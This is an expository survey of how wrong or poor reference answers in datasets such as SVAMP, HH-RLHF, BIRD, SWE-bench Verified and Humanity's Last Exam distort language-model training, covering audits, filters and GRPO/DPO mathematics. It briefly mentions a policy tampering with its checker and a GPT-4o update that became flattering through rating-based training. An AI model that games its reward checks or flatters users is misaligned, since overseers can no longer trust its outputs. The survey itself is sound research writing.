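# Incorrect and undesirable reference answers in the self-improvement training of language models

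## Reference answers and the training methods that use them

A reference answer, or gold answer, is the response that a training procedure treats as right or best for a given prompt. Datasets for language models contain millions of them, such as the final number in a school arithmetic problem, a worked proof, or the reply an annotator preferred out of two. Several of the main methods for improving a language model after its initial, general training let the model produce output and then train it toward the reference answer. These methods work as intended only if the reference answers are good targets, and some are incorrect or undesirable.

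In one problem from SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems, Allan brings 5 balloons to the park, Jake brings 6, and Jake buys 3 more there. The question is how many balloons Jake brought to the park. The stored answer is 9, but the right answer is 6, as *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) notes in a list of faulty benchmark items. A false belief about Jake's balloons would be harmless, but training toward the 9 may teach a model, so far as one example can, to add the numbers near Jake's name and ignore the word "bring". That habit would often give the right answer, because many other word problems do call for adding.

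The other example comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers marked the better of two model responses. A user asks whether Austria is a good place to take a vacation. The preferred response begins "Possibly. Can I ask some questions?" and then advises the user to think about any questions before giving an answer. It contains nothing about Austria. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reprints the pair. The rejected response only repeats the user's question, so the crowdworker made a sensible choice. The preferred response is still poor, and a model trained toward it would learn to answer a plain request for advice by hedging and confusing who is asking the questions.

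### Policy, rollout and verifier

Researchers call the model under training the policy, a word from reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$ the policy assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. It does so one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

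Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$. Training changes $\theta$, which changes how likely each response is. In the simplest case, moving a model toward a response means raising that response's probability.

A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. Sampling is random, so most of a policy's rollouts on the balloon problem can end with the answer 6 and a few with 9.

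The verifier is the program or model that compares a rollout with the reference and returns a reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), describes a very simple one for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A program extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored label. A match earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero, regardless of the reasoning that precedes the number.

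These parts form a loop in which the policy generates an output, something compares it with a reference, and an update moves the policy toward whatever the comparison favoured. In the broad sense, self-improvement is any training that compares the model's own output with a stored standard, which usually comes from an outside source such as an annotator, a textbook or a stronger model. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a narrower version in which the model generates several candidates, a filter keeps some of them, and those become the next round's training text. STaR, a method from 2022, filters by whether the final answer is correct.

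### Four uses of a reference

The most familiar use is as an answer key. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt and each receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

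If six of eight rollouts on the balloon problem end in 6 and two end in 9, and the key holds the right answer, 6, then six rewards are 1 and two are 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update makes the tokens in the right rollouts more likely and those in the wrong rollouts less likely, with limits on how far the policy may move in one step. If the key held 9 instead, the six rollouts ending in 6 would get a reward of 0 and the two ending in 9 would get 1.

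An advantage measures a rollout's reward only relative to the others in its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than older algorithms, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that round. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a correct step or a mistaken one. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned reward model. In RLVR, a verifier with an answer key supplies the rewards instead, and the reference affects training only through those rewards.

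A reference can also serve as text to copy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes the stored response $y^\star$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{j}\log \pi_\theta(y^\star_j\mid x,\,y^\star_{<j})$$

which is to say that it raises the probability of each token of the reference, given the ones before. There is no rollout and no verifier. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, note that the average of this loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution over responses coincides with the distribution in the data. At that optimum the model would reproduce the data's mistakes too, as often as the data contains them. Plain SFT is hardly self-improvement, since the model generates nothing. It belongs here because self-improvement methods such as STaR finish with the same loss, applied to text that the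 model wrote and the filter kept.

A training method can instead give the reference to a teacher as a hint. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the problem, while the teacher's also contains the reference solution and an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. In the paper's example, the problem is to find the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$, and the teacher's prompt adds the working, $6x+2$, and the result, 14.

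The student then writes a rollout $\hat y$. The teacher writes nothing. At each position in the student's text both copies compute a probability distribution over the next token, and training reduces the distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}}=\sum_{n} D\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y^\star,\,\hat y_{<n})\;\Big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,\hat y_{<n})\Big)$$

$D$ is a divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, Zhao and colleagues average it over the length of the rollout. During the update, the teacher's distribution is a fixed target and only the student's changes. Unlike GRPO, this method gives a separate signal at each token, so it does not need a group of rollouts to compare. It also does not need to check the final answer. The reference affects training only by changing the teacher's next-token predictions.

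Preference training uses the reference as the better half of a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a loss (DPO) that needs only a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $g(y)$, the gain of a response, is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Despite the similar name, the reference policy is unrelated to the reference answer, which in DPO is $y_w$.

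The DPO loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against that frozen copy. This can happen even if the chosen response itself becomes less likely, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) discusses cases in which both probabilities drop. "Toward the reference" therefore describes DPO less precisely than it describes SFT. On the Austria pair, the model could lower the loss largely by no longer echoing questions. If the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues, the model has little else to gain from this pair.

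The pairs of chosen and rejected responses can come from annotators who compare two model outputs, as in HH-RLHF. The self-play method of Chen and colleagues skips this comparison and always treats the stored response as chosen and the model's own response as rejected. In one of their examples, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The stored reply says it lacks current data and names buses, while the model's reply says 55% travel by car. The stored reply is chosen because it came from the dataset, whether or not it is correct.

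*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of SFT, GRPO and DPO in the same form. Each gradient (the direction in which an update moves the parameters) is a sum of terms that raise the probability of some token, each multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the tokens come from the reference and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model generates the tokens and the coefficient depends on the advantage. DPO gives the chosen response a positive coefficient and the rejected one a negative coefficient. OPSD came later, but one variant that Zhao and colleagues describe has the same form, and its coefficient at each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. A flaw in the reference therefore affects the parameters either through the text that training makes more likely or through the coefficients on text that the model wrote.

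### Incorrect and undesirable references

The balloon answer and the Austria answer are bad in different senses. An incorrect reference is false, or fails the task, in a domain where someone can check. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write $y^\star(x)$ for the true solution and $\tilde y(x)$ for the label used in training. The reference is incorrect when the two differ. In the formulas above, $y^\star$ is instead the stored response, whether or not it is true. For programming tasks, the reference may be a set of tests instead of an answer, and it is incorrect if the tests require the wrong behaviour.

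An undesirable reference is a response that is worse than available alternatives, or bad in itself, on a task where quality is a matter of preference, such as giving advice, summarizing, writing stories or choosing a tone. A response can meet one of these conditions without the other. The Austria response is better than the other response in its pair but bad in itself. A competent but dull summary may be fine in itself but worse than what the policy already writes, in which case training the policy toward it makes the policy's summaries worse.

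Such tasks have no true solution, so a reference can only be compared with other responses and people's judgements of them. Annotators are usually asked which response is better, and one can be better even when both are mediocre. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later collection of human judgements, can declare that neither response is valid, but the instructions reserve this for egregious failures. If both responses merely leave room for improvement, the annotator has to pick one, and DPO will treat it as the response to favour. Some researchers in these domains instead use references to help a model judge other responses. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes self-improvement of this kind, with reference responses from DeepSeek-V3 and, for comparison, from the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The weaker model's responses are not incorrect as a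 class, though they might be considered undesirable in comparison with DeepSeek-V3's.

It is also sometimes unclear whether a reference answer is incorrect. In one GSM8K problem, two people catch starfish, sea horses and clownfish, and the question asks how many fish they caught. The reference answer, 32, includes the starfish, but starfish are not fish, and leaving them out gives 17. The question itself is flawed, and either number would be a defensible reference answer.

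### Errors in the reference and errors in the verifier

A reward can be wrong even when the reference is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal, though a string-matching checker may reject one when the reference is the other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". In the balloon problem, by contrast, the verifier correctly finds that a response of 6 doesn't match the reference answer of 9, but the reference is wrong.

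Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also distinguish errors in the reference answer from errors in the function that checks whether a response is equivalent to it. The reward depends on both. A practical test is whether a perfect verifier would still give the wrong reward. If it would, the reference answer is at fault.

HotPotQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, has a question whose stored answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault". "Salma Hayek" is just as good, but a strict verifier will mark it wrong. One could blame the verifier for being too rigid or the answer key for listing only one form, so cases like this need a convention. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* counts an item as mislabelled only if the stored answer is not valid. This rule is sensible because the key here is incomplete but not incorrect.

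Both faults can cause false negatives (right responses that go unrewarded) and false positives (wrong responses that are rewarded). A wrong key affects only its own prompt, where every right response goes unrewarded and any response that repeats the error is rewarded. A verifier's misreading tends to depend on the form of the response, so a checker that cannot parse fractions will reject them on every prompt where they occur. Gupta and Joshi identify other sources of error on the verifier's side, including the step that extracts the answer from the response and any access that lets the policy tamper with the checker. Zhu and Kang think ordinary engineering can often fix verifier errors, but they consider wrong annotations harder to fix because correcting them means going back to the questions one at a time.

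Only methods that use the reference as an answer key depend on a verifier. SFT, OPSD and DPO put the reference unchanged into the loss or the teacher's prompt, so even a perfect verifier of rollouts would not remove a bad reference.

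## How reference answers come to be incorrect or undesirable

The causes of wrong reference answers are easiest to see in Text2SQL, the task of turning a question about a database into a query in SQL, the standard database language. An auditor can run the reference query and compare the result with what the question asked for. In BIRD, a widely used Text2SQL dataset, human annotators wrote each item's question, its reference query and, often, a note with background knowledge. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked part of BIRD and a second dataset, Spider 2.0-Snow. The faulty items they describe cover most of the ways a checkable reference can be wrong.

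### Causes of incorrect references

Some reference answers are wrong because annotators made mistakes. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most enrollees from grades 1 through 12. The annotator's note equates those grades with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. The reference query ranks schools by K-12 enrolment, so it can return the wrong school. In a motor-racing database, "+1 Lap" marks a driver who finished one lap behind the leader. The annotators didn't know this and left such drivers out when a question asked who had finished. In more than half of the faulty BIRD items, the annotators misunderstood the database, for example by using the table that records who edited a post when the question asks who wrote it.

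In other items the question is ambiguous. One BIRD question asks for the "Doctor's diagnosis" from a medical database that has a "Diagnosis" column in both its examinations table and its patients table. The annotator had to pick one, and a policy that picks the other gets no reward, even though its reading is just as reasonable. As with the starfish problem, a different reference answer would not help much, because the flaw is in the question.

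A clear question can also have several valid answers when the dataset stores only one. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow items, the reference query removes quotation marks from its output. The questions don't ask for this, but the evaluator rejects any output that keeps the marks. Under the convention used for the "Salma Hayek" case, these references are incomplete rather than incorrect, but a policy in training would get zero reward for keeping the marks either way.

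Zhu and Kang found the same fault in mathematics. They took roughly 15,000 problems from the DeepScaleR training set that a 7-billion-parameter model had apparently answered wrongly, and asked a stronger model, GPT-5 Pro, to list every valid answer to each. The stored answer was incomplete in 9.0% of cases. In total, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and had been rejected because the stored answer was incomplete or the equivalence checker failed.

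The answer key of the DeepScaleR dataset also depends partly on a model. Its builders used Gemini 1.5 Pro to extract the answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). If the model copies out an intermediate result instead of the final answer, a correct solution yields an incorrect reference. The risk is greater when a model writes the reference itself. Gupta and Joshi report on tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites for programming tasks. Of these tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

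Tests written by people have faults too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and has to change the code, and its change counts as correct only if it passes every test. The tests come from the project's own fix, so passing them sometimes requires details that only this fix had. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import by name a function called "get_annotation", which the original fix added but the task description doesn't mention, so a correct fix without it fails. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three separate issues and the tests check all of them, but the description covers only one.

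Tests can also be too lenient. BIRD compares what two queries return from one database, so a wrong query may return the right rows by luck. One item asks which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorts lap times as text, which would put a lap of 11 minutes ahead of a lap of 2 minutes, because the character "1" comes before "2". The original data didn't expose this error, and Jin and Zhu had to add an invented lap of just over 11 minutes to make the query fail. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, has the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, the share of problems that models appeared to solve fell by up to 28.9%.

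### Measured error rates

Zhu and Kang's audit is the most relevant to training because it covers training data. They drew 600 items at random from BIRD's training set. One author proposed a correction for each faulty item and a second checked it, repeating the process until the correction passed. Another author settled the two disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. Models trained on the corrected items did better than models trained on the originals.

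The 62% includes items with a fault in any part, so the share with an incorrect reference answer is probably lower. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, an evaluation subset with 498 distinct questions. This version corrects only the reference queries, leaving faulty questions and notes unchanged, and it changes 16.1% of the items. Jin and Zhu corrected everything they could in 100 items from the larger set that Mini-Dev belongs to. They found 48 faulty items and changed the query in 41, the question in 19 and the note in 17. One likely reason they changed a larger share of queries is that rewriting an unclear question often requires rewriting its query too. These figures suggest that somewhere between a sixth and two fifths of BIRD's reference queries need changing.

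The measured error rate also depends on how thoroughly the auditors check. The company Arcwise had earlier found errors in 161 of the 498 Mini-Dev items (32.3%). Jin and Zhu found errors in 263 of the same items (52.8%). They first had an AI agent test each reference query step by step against the database and write a report. Two authors independently reviewed every flagged item, and all four authors discussed any disagreements. They then searched the same databases for more errors of the same kinds, and added the ones that Arcwise had found. People confirmed every error in the final count, so false alarms should be rare, but they may have missed unusual errors that the agent did not flag. The true rate is therefore more likely to be above 52.8% than below it. The same procedure found errors in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public reference queries (62.8%).

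Two older figures appear often in this literature. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. The HumanEval figure, about 18 of 164 problems, comes from the same work that expanded the tests. The PRM800K figure deserves less weight because it comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a paper about a training method, not an audit. It also covers only step labels, many of which can be wrong even when all of a dataset's final answers are right.

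There is less evidence for mathematics training sets. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) inspected open-rs, a set of about 7,000 problems compiled from other mathematics datasets, most of which had supposedly already undergone some curation. They report "an error rate of 15", presumably per cent, but do not state how many problems they checked.

*TinyV* (2025) examined responses to problems in Big-Math, a collection of over 250,000 problems. A rule-based checker had rejected 226,000 responses, but 38.5% of them were correct. The main cause was language, for example when the reference or the response contained words as well as numbers. The two language models that reviewed the rejections found only three questions with an incorrect reference, though they were judging responses against the references and so may have missed others. Still, the result suggests that in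 some mathematics datasets the checker causes many more wrong rewards than incorrect references do.

Developers also use Big-Math, along with DAPO-Math and NuminaMath, to assemble larger training sets. They rarely re-check the answers by hand at this scale. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) describes a typical procedure, in which automatic filters discarded 94% of about a million candidate problems. The effect of such filters on the share of incorrect references depends on how they treat difficult questions.

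### Why hard questions have more wrong answers

A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it always answers correctly, so developers select difficult questions. They usually measure difficulty by having a model attempt each question several times and counting how often its answer matches the reference. An incorrect reference distorts this count. A model that solves the balloon problem every time would never match a stored answer of 9, so this very easy question would look impossibly hard.

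A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 references are wrong, and that a difficulty filter keeps 10% of the sound items and 80% of the wrong ones. It keeps 95 of the 950 sound items and 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The filtered set then has 135 items, of which 40, or 30%, are wrong. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the references is wrong and the filter keeps a share $k_w$ of the wrong items and $k_s$ of the sound ones, the new share is

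$$\varepsilon'=\frac{\varepsilon\,k_w}{\varepsilon\,k_w+(1-\varepsilon)\,k_s}$$

The filter affects the error rate only through the ratio $k_w/k_s$, which is 8 in this illustration. A filter that kept both kinds of item equally often would leave the error rate at 5%, however strict it was.

Some filters remove questions with correct references much more often than questions with incorrect ones. *ReDiPPO* (2026) describes a filter that has the policy answer each question eight times and discards the question only if all eight responses match the reference. An incorrect reference will almost always survive this, because the model would have to give that same incorrect answer all eight times for the filter to remove it. Nearly all the questions that the filter removes have correct references.

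*rStar2-Agent* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It had a model write 16 responses to each problem in one of its sources and kept the problem only if at least two responses matched the stored answer. This removes most wrong references that no model would arrive at, but not those that reflect a common mistake. In the balloon example, a quarter of the policy's rollouts ended in 9. At that rate, a stored 9 would pass the filter about 94% of the time. A sound but difficult problem that the model solves once in 50 attempts would pass only about 4% of the time, so the filter also removes most of the hardest problems. *MiroMind-M1* similarly loses hard problems from sources that come with difficulty estimates, since it drops problems that a model solved either in every attempt or in none.

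Annotators and models sometimes make the same mistake. Several of BIRD's reference queries leave out the keyword DISTINCT, so they count duplicates that should be ignored. When Jin and Zhu corrected these queries, the model SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two questions because it had left out DISTINCT too.

A count of zero matches is a noisy sign that a reference answer is wrong. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained a small model on 1,023 competition problems and set aside 218 for which it had earned no reward in training. When they later sampled 128 responses to each problem, 116 of the 218 had at least one correct response. They also compared which problems two evaluations classed as hard. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems classed as hard by either evaluation were classed as hard by both. They estimate that 90% agreement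 would take about 242 attempts per problem. With the usual 8 or 16, a developer often can't tell whether a question got no matches because it is hard, because the samples were unlucky, or because its reference answer is wrong.

The audits fit the idea that incorrect reference answers are more common among harder problems. Some problems in open-rs looked trivial but were labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that almost all of these had incorrect answers. This is close to direct evidence, because problems that looked easy but were hard for models usually turned out to have wrong answers.

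OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also started from failures, in this case the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently when it attempted every task 64 times. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team re-checked any problem that an engineer reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. These percentages cover only the audited tasks. If all the other tasks were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. Even that is a high share, because OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults and had three experts review each task.

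Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, deliberately chosen so that leading models would fail them. The company FutureHouse audited its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using a literature-search agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Ríos attributes the errors to how the questions were selected, but weak reviewing may also have contributed. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy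 in full. The two causes would reinforce each other, since a hasty review is least likely to catch errors in difficult questions.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Only 668 items passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and left the other 689 as uncertain. Some revisions could concern the question or explanation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. On the items where the question or answer had been wrong, the accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the corrections.

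Some errors remained even after this review. For *The Missing Primitive* (2026), experts checked 200 text-only problems that Zhai and colleagues had passed or revised. They excluded 18 as unsuitable, and 15 of the remaining 182 (about 8%) still had incorrect official answers. Thirteen of these were mathematical errors, and the other two were corrupted strings.

Most of these audits examine benchmarks, which people have a reason to check because they use them to compare models. Training data get less attention. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* notes that Text2SQL training data remain largely unverified. Benchmark error rates do not apply directly to training data, particularly when the benchmark deliberately collects questions at the edge of what experts can answer. But a training set becomes more like such a benchmark when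 developers filter it for difficulty.

### Two faults of preference references

When quality is a matter of preference, a stored pair of responses can be faulty in two ways. The chosen response may be worse than the rejected one, or it may be better but still bad, as in the Austria example. Swapping the responses fixes the first fault but would make the Austria pair worse. Fixing that pair requires a better response, which neither the annotator nor the dataset has.

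Pairs can end up reversed because people disagree about which response is better. Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers behind its preference data only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practically useful to a third. Even if each annotator sincerely and consistently applies their own meaning, a dataset that mixes their choices does not reflect any single idea of a good response.

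Annotators also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model responses on a 100-point scale, and found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall rate unless the people who rated many similar pairs were much more consistent than the rest, so the overall rate is safer to rely on. One person rated the same reply to "Hello", a friendly greeting and an offer of help, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and probably had no preference about it.

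The wording of a request can change how harmful people judge it to be. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. The comparison used only three pairs of prompts, so the rate could easily differ for other prompts.

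Averaging over many annotators would remove most such errors if they were random, but in PluriHarms they were not. Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Nearly a fifth of the labels therefore depended on which annotators were included, though this doesn't prove that the consistent ones were right.

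It is uncertain how much of this applies to DPO data. Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores, whereas DPO requires only a choice between two responses, and someone whose scores drift may still choose the same response every time. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Preferences are likely to be least stable when the responses are close in quality or the question involves values.

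Many annotators share the same biases. They may prefer a response that agrees with the user because it is pleasant to read, or a long response because it can look thorough if they don't check it, even when a less welcome or shorter response is more accurate. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company concluded that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Adding more annotators would not correct such biases, because the new annotators would tend to share them.

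In many datasets a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences), rather than a person, chooses the better response. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair in which the reward model preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one by 6.2 points. The policy preferred the correct answer by 5.5 points, measured as $\beta$ times the difference between the two gains in the DPO formula. One way to select training data is to choose the pairs on which the policy disagrees most with the labels, on the theory that it has the most to learn from them. This pair would score $6.2+5.5=11.7$, nearly seven times the average, and would be among the first selected. As with the difficulty filter, the incorrect label makes the example appear especially useful for training.

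Huang and colleagues propose a score that subtracts the strength of the policy's own preference, whichever response it prefers. The faulty pair then scores $6.2-5.5=0.7$, which is below average. They asked GPT-4 to judge the top 10% of pairs ranked by each method, and it agreed with the existing labels more often on the pairs chosen by the new score. The new score favours pairs on which the policy is undecided, so it would also pass over correctly labelled pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong.

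A chosen response can be bad because the annotator had no good option. Both responses may contain false statements, or both may help with a request that the model should have refused. The annotator picks the less harmful one, and training then favours it. The comparison records only which response was preferred, so the dataset doesn't show whether that response was good.

Human-written references can also become undesirable as models improve. A summary or piece of advice written several years ago may have been much better than anything a model could produce then, but raters now often prefer a model's response. The age of the data matters most for methods in which nobody compares the two responses, such as the self-play method of Chen and colleagues, which always favours the stored one. Once the policy writes better responses than the dataset contains, the method's pairs rank the worse response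 higher, even though no annotator made a mistake.

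## What a wrong answer key does in reinforcement learning

Suppose a policy generates eight rollouts for the balloon problem, where the right answer is 6 but the answer key gives 9. Five rollouts end in 6, two end in 9, and one adds all three numbers in the problem and ends in 14. The verifier correctly compares each answer with the key, so the two rollouts ending in 9 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The table shows the resulting advantages, along with those the same rollouts would get with a correct key.

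| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage, key holds 9 | Advantage, key holds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (true) | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 9 | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 14 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The policy solved the problem in most of its attempts, and the update makes that solution less likely. The five rollouts that answered 6 get the same negative advantage as the one that answered 14, because none of the six matched the key. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the update also lowers the probability of the reasoning that led to 6, such as the remark that Jake bought the last 3 balloons at the park and therefore didn't bring them. It also raises the probability of the reasoning that led to 9.

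In GRPO, if $m$ of $G$ rollouts match the key, each match gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$ and each other rollout gets $-\sqrt{m/(G-m)}$. If the key is incorrectly 9, a single rollout ending in 9 among eight would get +2.65, so GRPO reinforces each rollout with the wrong answer most strongly when that answer is rare. If no rollout ends in 9, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt in that round.

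### Active and inactive wrong references

Yang and colleagues call a wrong reference answer active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. An active one steers the policy toward a wrong answer, while an inactive one wastes the rollouts and keeps the policy from learning what it could have from the question with a correct key.

Formally, a wrong reference $\tilde y(x)$ is active if $\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)>0$. Nearly every wrong reference meets this definition, since a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability. The answer's frequency within a group of rollouts matters more in practice. An answer with a 25% chance per rollout appears at least once in eight rollouts about 90% of the time. At 1% per rollout it appears in about 8% of groups, and at 0.1% in fewer than 1%. A reference can also become active or inactive during training, as the policy starts or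 stops making a particular mistake. Most wrong references that survive a filter like the one in *rStar2-Agent*, which requires some model responses to match the stored answer, are active.

Yang and colleagues created inactive references by replacing correct answers with strings that the model was unlikely to write. Active references were harder to create because the model may not produce a fixed wrong answer in a given round. If 400 mislabelled questions each had a 50% chance per rollout of producing the stored error, the chance that all 400 would do so within eight rollouts is only about 21%. The researchers therefore drew the wrong answer from the policy's current mistakes each time. This makes their version harsher than a real answer key, because some rollout always matches the wrong answer. But their target also keeps changing, while a real key stays the same throughout training, so the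 policy has less chance to settle on one wrong answer. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what GRPO does when the verifier makes random mistakes. Their analysis concerns one prompt at a time. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong response. The verifier rewards a right response with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a wrong response with probability FPR (the false positive rate). The difference between them is Youden's J:

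$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has $J=1$. A verifier that guesses at random has $J=0$, and one that rewards wrong responses more often than right ones has a negative $J$.

The reward has mean $q=\text{TPR}-Jp$ and standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a right response has an average advantage of $(\text{TPR}-q)/\sigma$ and a wrong one has $(\text{FPR}-q)/\sigma$. The gap between them is $J/\sigma$.

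To see how this gap changes the policy, write $p$ as $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is an adjustable parameter. The expected update changes $z$ at a rate of $-\eta\,p(1-p)\,J/\sigma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction in which the share of wrong responses changes. If $J>0$, the share falls toward zero. If $J=0$, there is no systematic change, and the policy drifts only because of random sampling. If $J<0$, the share rises toward one.

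As long as $J$ is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with a verifier with $J=0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. The delay can be much longer near the end of training. Under their equation, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a right response, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does. Reducing the remaining share to a hundredth then takes 100 times as long instead of 10 times.

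The result depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is right. They do not depend on the question or on anything else in the response.
- Updates are small, and each uses fresh rollouts from the current policy.
- The equation describes the average update. With a finite group of rollouts, the policy fluctuates around that path.
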